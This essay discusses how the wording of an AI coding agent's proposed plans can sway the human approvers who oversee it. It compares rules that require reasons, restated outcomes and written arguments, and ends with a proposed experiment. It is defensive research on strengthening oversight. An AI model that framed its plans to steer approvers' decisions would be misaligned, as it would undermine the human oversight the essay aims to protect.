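Existing rules and products mostly require a record of who approved something, and require reasons mainly when someone says no. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee and overrule them. When such a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, and the system must log who confirmed it. The Act does not require those two people to write down why they agreed.

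On GitHub, where programmers and coding agents propose changes to software, reviewers can approve a change without writing anything, but must leave a comment if they formally request changes. In 2025, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for permission in a similar way. Users could simply say yes, or say no and tell the agent what to do differently. Asking for a comment on a rejection is useful because the programmer or agent needs to know what to fix, but it also makes approval the easier choice.

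### Five versions of the rule

A company could ask for reasons in several ways, which would probably have different effects.

| Rule | Likely effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A box for reasons after the approval click | No effect on how wording influenced the click; approvers may become less willing to reconsider | Certain for the click, which comes first; moderate for the reluctance |
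| Advance notice of a review by someone whose views are unknown | More careful checking, but the framing effect could shrink or grow | Weak for framing, because the few experiments point in different directions |
| Review by someone known to want speed | Choices move towards the quicker plan; framing may grow if approvers rush | Moderate for the move; weak for framing |
| Reasons only for rejection | More approvals in both frames, including approvals of bad plans | Moderate, but indirect |
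| Outcomes restated as gains and losses before the decision | A framing effect perhaps half as large | Fairly strong if approvers read both descriptions; weak if they must write them |

If a box for reasons appears only after approvers click, they will at first use it to defend a choice they have already made. Once they have learned to expect the box, it works more like advance notice that they must give reasons, as the opioid prompt could for clinicians who had seen it before. The students studied by LeBoeuf and Shafir and by Jou and colleagues could also expect to give reasons, and they still showed framing effects. A familiar box is therefore very unlikely to eliminate the effect, though it might reduce it.

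A rule comes closest to the conditions under which psychologists expect accountability to help when approvers know in advance that they will answer to a reviewer whose views they don't know. An approver preparing for questions might ask where the agent got its one-third chance, or whether the company has an old backup, and the answer might make one plan clearly better. But if the figures are right and there is no backup, the approver still has to choose between two defensible plans and has only the agent's wording to start from. It is uncertain whether expecting a reviewer would weaken or strengthen the influence of that wording.

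If Plan A takes ten minutes, Plan B takes six hours, and the reviewer is known to want speed, approvers have a reason to choose Plan A in either frame. This would shrink the framing effect without making anyone think harder. If both plans take equally long, approvers can please the reviewer only by deciding faster. In *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, Kreiner and Gamliel found in three experiments that encouraging people to answer quickly increased the bias. A reviewer who wants speed might therefore make the choice between Plan A and Plan B depend more on wording, but this is far from certain, because time limits have had mixed effects on risky-choice framing.

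Requiring reasons only for rejection could make approvers look better protected from framing than they are. Suppose the agent recommends Plan A and, to use invented figures, 70% of approvers accept it in the gain frame and 46% in the loss frame without the rule. If half of those who would have rejected it now accept to avoid writing an explanation, acceptance rises to 85% and 73%. The framing effect has fallen from 24 points to 12, although nobody has read the proposal more carefully. The same reluctance to write would also make approvers more likely to accept a flawed plan. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics when only a prescription required a reason, which suggests that people avoid the option that requires an explanation.

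### Reading both descriptions

Only the fifth rule gives approvers the information their frame leaves out. Under that rule, they would read that Plan A keeps 200 accounts and loses 400. They would also read that Plan B has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 and losing none, and a two-thirds chance of keeping none and losing all 600.

In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions like these reduced a framing effect of about 24 points to about 10. DeKay assigned extra participants to the complete descriptions so that the experiment could detect even a small remaining effect, and randomly varied which option came first. The result agrees with two earlier samples, 906 people online and 521 students, reported by DeKay and Dou (2024) in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. Complete descriptions left a significant effect in the online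 sample but not among the students, of whom only 38 read such descriptions.

Approvers often judge a single plan, so attribute framing is the closer comparison. Gamliel and Kreiner (2013), in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, asked 155 people at an Israeli train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read that 85% of the instructor's students passed their test the first time, and others that 15% failed. Those who read the pass rate gave ratings 0.62 standard deviations higher. When both groups read both figures, in opposite orders, the difference was still 0.52. The reduction could easily be due to chance, so adding the other figure may do little when people rate one option.

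In another experiment with 149 people, Gamliel and Kreiner described both outcomes in words and showed the percentages in a pie chart. The framing effect was no longer significant, whether the chart highlighted one outcome or coloured both equally. With the equally coloured chart, the difference was slightly reversed. The difference between the two charts fell just short of significance, so the evidence that the equally coloured chart works better is only suggestive. In later work with written and spoken messages, Kreiner and Gamliel reported that describing both sides moderates attribute framing (*Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, 2015).

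Showing both sides does not make a description neutral. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read survival rates for cancer treatments, with or without death rates, favoured surgery more than people who read only death rates. An approver who reads "keeps 200 and loses 400" may likewise pay more attention to one number than the other.

A standard form would still help. If the agent supplied only the numbers and the form always used the same words in the same order, the approver would never see the agent's choice between "keeps" and "loses", so that choice could not cause a framing effect. The form might still favour one plan, but it would do so for every proposal, and the company could test other wordings. Approvers could lose much of this protection if they read the agent's own description first.

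Health communication offers a precedent. Guidance from PIF, a British health information organisation, recommends telling patients both how many people out of 100 a treatment helps and how many it does not. It also cites research showing that risk graphics can work better without redundant death statistics. A form that states every number both ways may therefore be harder to use, so for a plan with dozens of steps it would be sensible to restate only the most important outcomes.

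### Explaining why some accounts are lost

The form should also explain why keeping some accounts means losing others. Jou and colleagues gave another 160 students versions of their problems that included such an explanation. In the disease problem, the explanation was that there was only enough medicine to cure 200 people, and dividing it among all 600 would give a one-third chance that everyone survived. With the explanations, students chose the certain option 48% of the time in the gain frame and 46% in the loss frame. Their reasons mentioned the other side of the outcome 38% of the time, compared with 19% without the explanations.

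In a second experiment, 160 students each made one choice, spent several minutes on another task, and then had to say how many lives or how much property the problem had left unmentioned. Only 41% gave the right number after the ordinary versions, against 89% after the explained ones. Nearly all the students remembered the numbers they had read, so most could have found the answer by subtraction. Jou and colleagues suggest that many students had not understood that the remaining people were certain to die.

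The form for the database could include the explanation that the agent has time to copy 200 accounts one by one before the disk fails, or can try to copy the whole disk at once, which has a one-third chance of working. This makes clear why Plan A loses 400 accounts, but it also adds facts that could affect the choice. After Jou and colleagues explained the problems, students tended to gamble when lives were at stake but choose the certain option for property. Explaining a plan may therefore change which option approvers prefer, even as it makes the wording less important.

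Restating the outcome can also remove an ambiguity. "Keeps 200 accounts" might mean that the company will never recover the other 400, or that engineers can restore them next week. A required field for permanently lost accounts would make the agent specify which before anyone decides.

### Making approvers write both sides

A company might prefer approvers to write the restatement themselves, since people can skim a completed form. But asking for both sides may not be enough. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) asked 170 people to list all their thoughts about a disease problem, positive and negative, before choosing. People listed about four on average. Those in the gain frame listed more arguments for the certain option than those in the loss frame, and chose it more often (71% against 55%).

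Wall and colleagues then controlled the order of the arguments in an experiment with 534 people. Some argued first for the option their frame usually favours (the certain option for gains, the gamble for losses), and others argued first for the opposite option. The framing effect, converted from the published statistics, was about 41 points when people began with the favoured option and 17 when they began with the other one. A further experiment with 576 people and a more vivid problem gave about 38 and 15 points. The difference was statistically significant in both experiments.

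This is some of the best evidence that a writing exercise can change a framing effect, but it applies only if the order of the arguments depends on the frame. A form that always asked for the case for Plan A first would start with the favoured option in the gain frame and the other option in the loss frame. On the figures from the first of these two experiments, the framing effect would be about 28 points with that form and about 30 with one that always started with Plan B. Someone would therefore have to identify the frame of each proposal and ask first for the case for the option it makes less attractive. Wall and colleagues also had no group that chose without listing arguments, so starting with the favoured option may have enlarged the effect as much as starting with the other one reduced it.

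Lists of advantages and disadvantages may work better in some cases, but the groups that Almashat and colleagues tested were too small to show this. None of these experiments had people restate each outcome as both a gain and a loss before choosing, so the written version of the rule is largely untested.

### What the rule would cost

The added time is the easiest drawback to estimate. Among the students who did not accept every AI suggestion, those who had to justify each decision took about 22 seconds longer on each one. At that rate, someone who approves 100 plans a day would spend about 37 more minutes on them. The extra 22 seconds would be worthwhile for a plan that could destroy customer accounts, but probably not for one that renames a file. An automatically completed form would take less of the approver's time, but someone would have to check that its numbers were right.

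Approvers under time pressure would also reuse phrases, as some of the students did within a single exercise. "Plan A limits our risk" could justify almost any cautious choice, so a reviewer would learn little from reading it repeatedly. Approvers would fall into this habit more slowly if they had to give reasons only for plans with serious or irreversible consequences.

A record of plausible reasons could also make people overconfident. Approvers may become surer of their choices, as Sieck and Yates's memo writers did, and managers may be reassured by reading the records. Both reasons in the database example would pass an audit, even if the approvals depended entirely on one word. A company that relied on those records might see less need for independent tests or backups.

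The rule could also make approvers choose whatever is safest for them. Suppose Plan B has an even chance of keeping all 600 accounts or none. It would keep 300 on average, compared with 200 for Plan A, but an approver who dreads explaining the loss of every account may still choose Plan A. Another approver might reject both plans, leaving the disk to fail while the agent looks for a third. Accountability has made people more cautious in some experiments, though caution is not always a mistake. The students who had to justify accepting and rejecting AI suggestions did not reject more of the sound ones, but they were anonymous and nobody could blame them for a bad result.

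### An experiment that would answer the question

A simpler version of the timing experiment outlined earlier could use the database example as its main task and recruit people who approve software changes or agents' plans at work. Each person would read the two plans in one frame, under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Before reading the plans | After the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | No notice | Reads the complete description and may change the choice |
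| Reasons announced before reading | Learns that a reviewer with unknown views will question the written reasons | Reads the complete description and may change the choice |
| Reasons announced after choosing | No notice | Learns about the reviewer and writes reasons, then reads the complete description and may change the choice |

People in the second condition would write their reasons before their first choice. The others would spend about as long on an unrelated question about the database, so that the delay alone could not explain a difference between conditions. Half the people in each condition would see the gain frame and half the loss frame, making six groups.

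The main outcome would be the framing effect on the first choice, and the researchers would test whether early notice changes it. People in the first and third conditions have the same experience until they make their first choice, so the researchers can combine them into one large comparison group. The researchers would use the final choice to test whether late notice makes people stick to their first answer. If it does, the framing effect should shrink less in the third condition than in the first after people read the complete description.

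If early notice halves a 24-point framing effect, an experiment with 525 people in each group, or 3,150 in all, would have about a 90% chance of detecting it. The margin of error on the change would be about 7 points, so a measured change near zero would rule out a halving. In the final choice, the complete description might halve the effect among people who give no reasons but leave it unchanged among those who have just defended their choice. If so, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

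Giving each person four problems, rather than one, would reduce the number of people needed to about 1,260, if one person's answers to different problems have a correlation of 0.2. DeKay also gave each person several problems. People in the third condition would have to make all four first choices before learning about the reviewer, because late notice can surprise them only once. The researchers could also include a few plans with planted errors and a few in which the gamble is clearly better, to show whether any protection against wording comes with better judgment or just with more rejections and more caution.

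Two more groups, one for each frame, could restate every outcome as gains and losses before choosing, without giving reasons. This would add 1,050 people if each person gets one problem, or 420 if each gets four. Comparing these groups with the ones that give reasons would show whether a company should ask its approvers to defend a choice or to describe what each plan keeps and loses.
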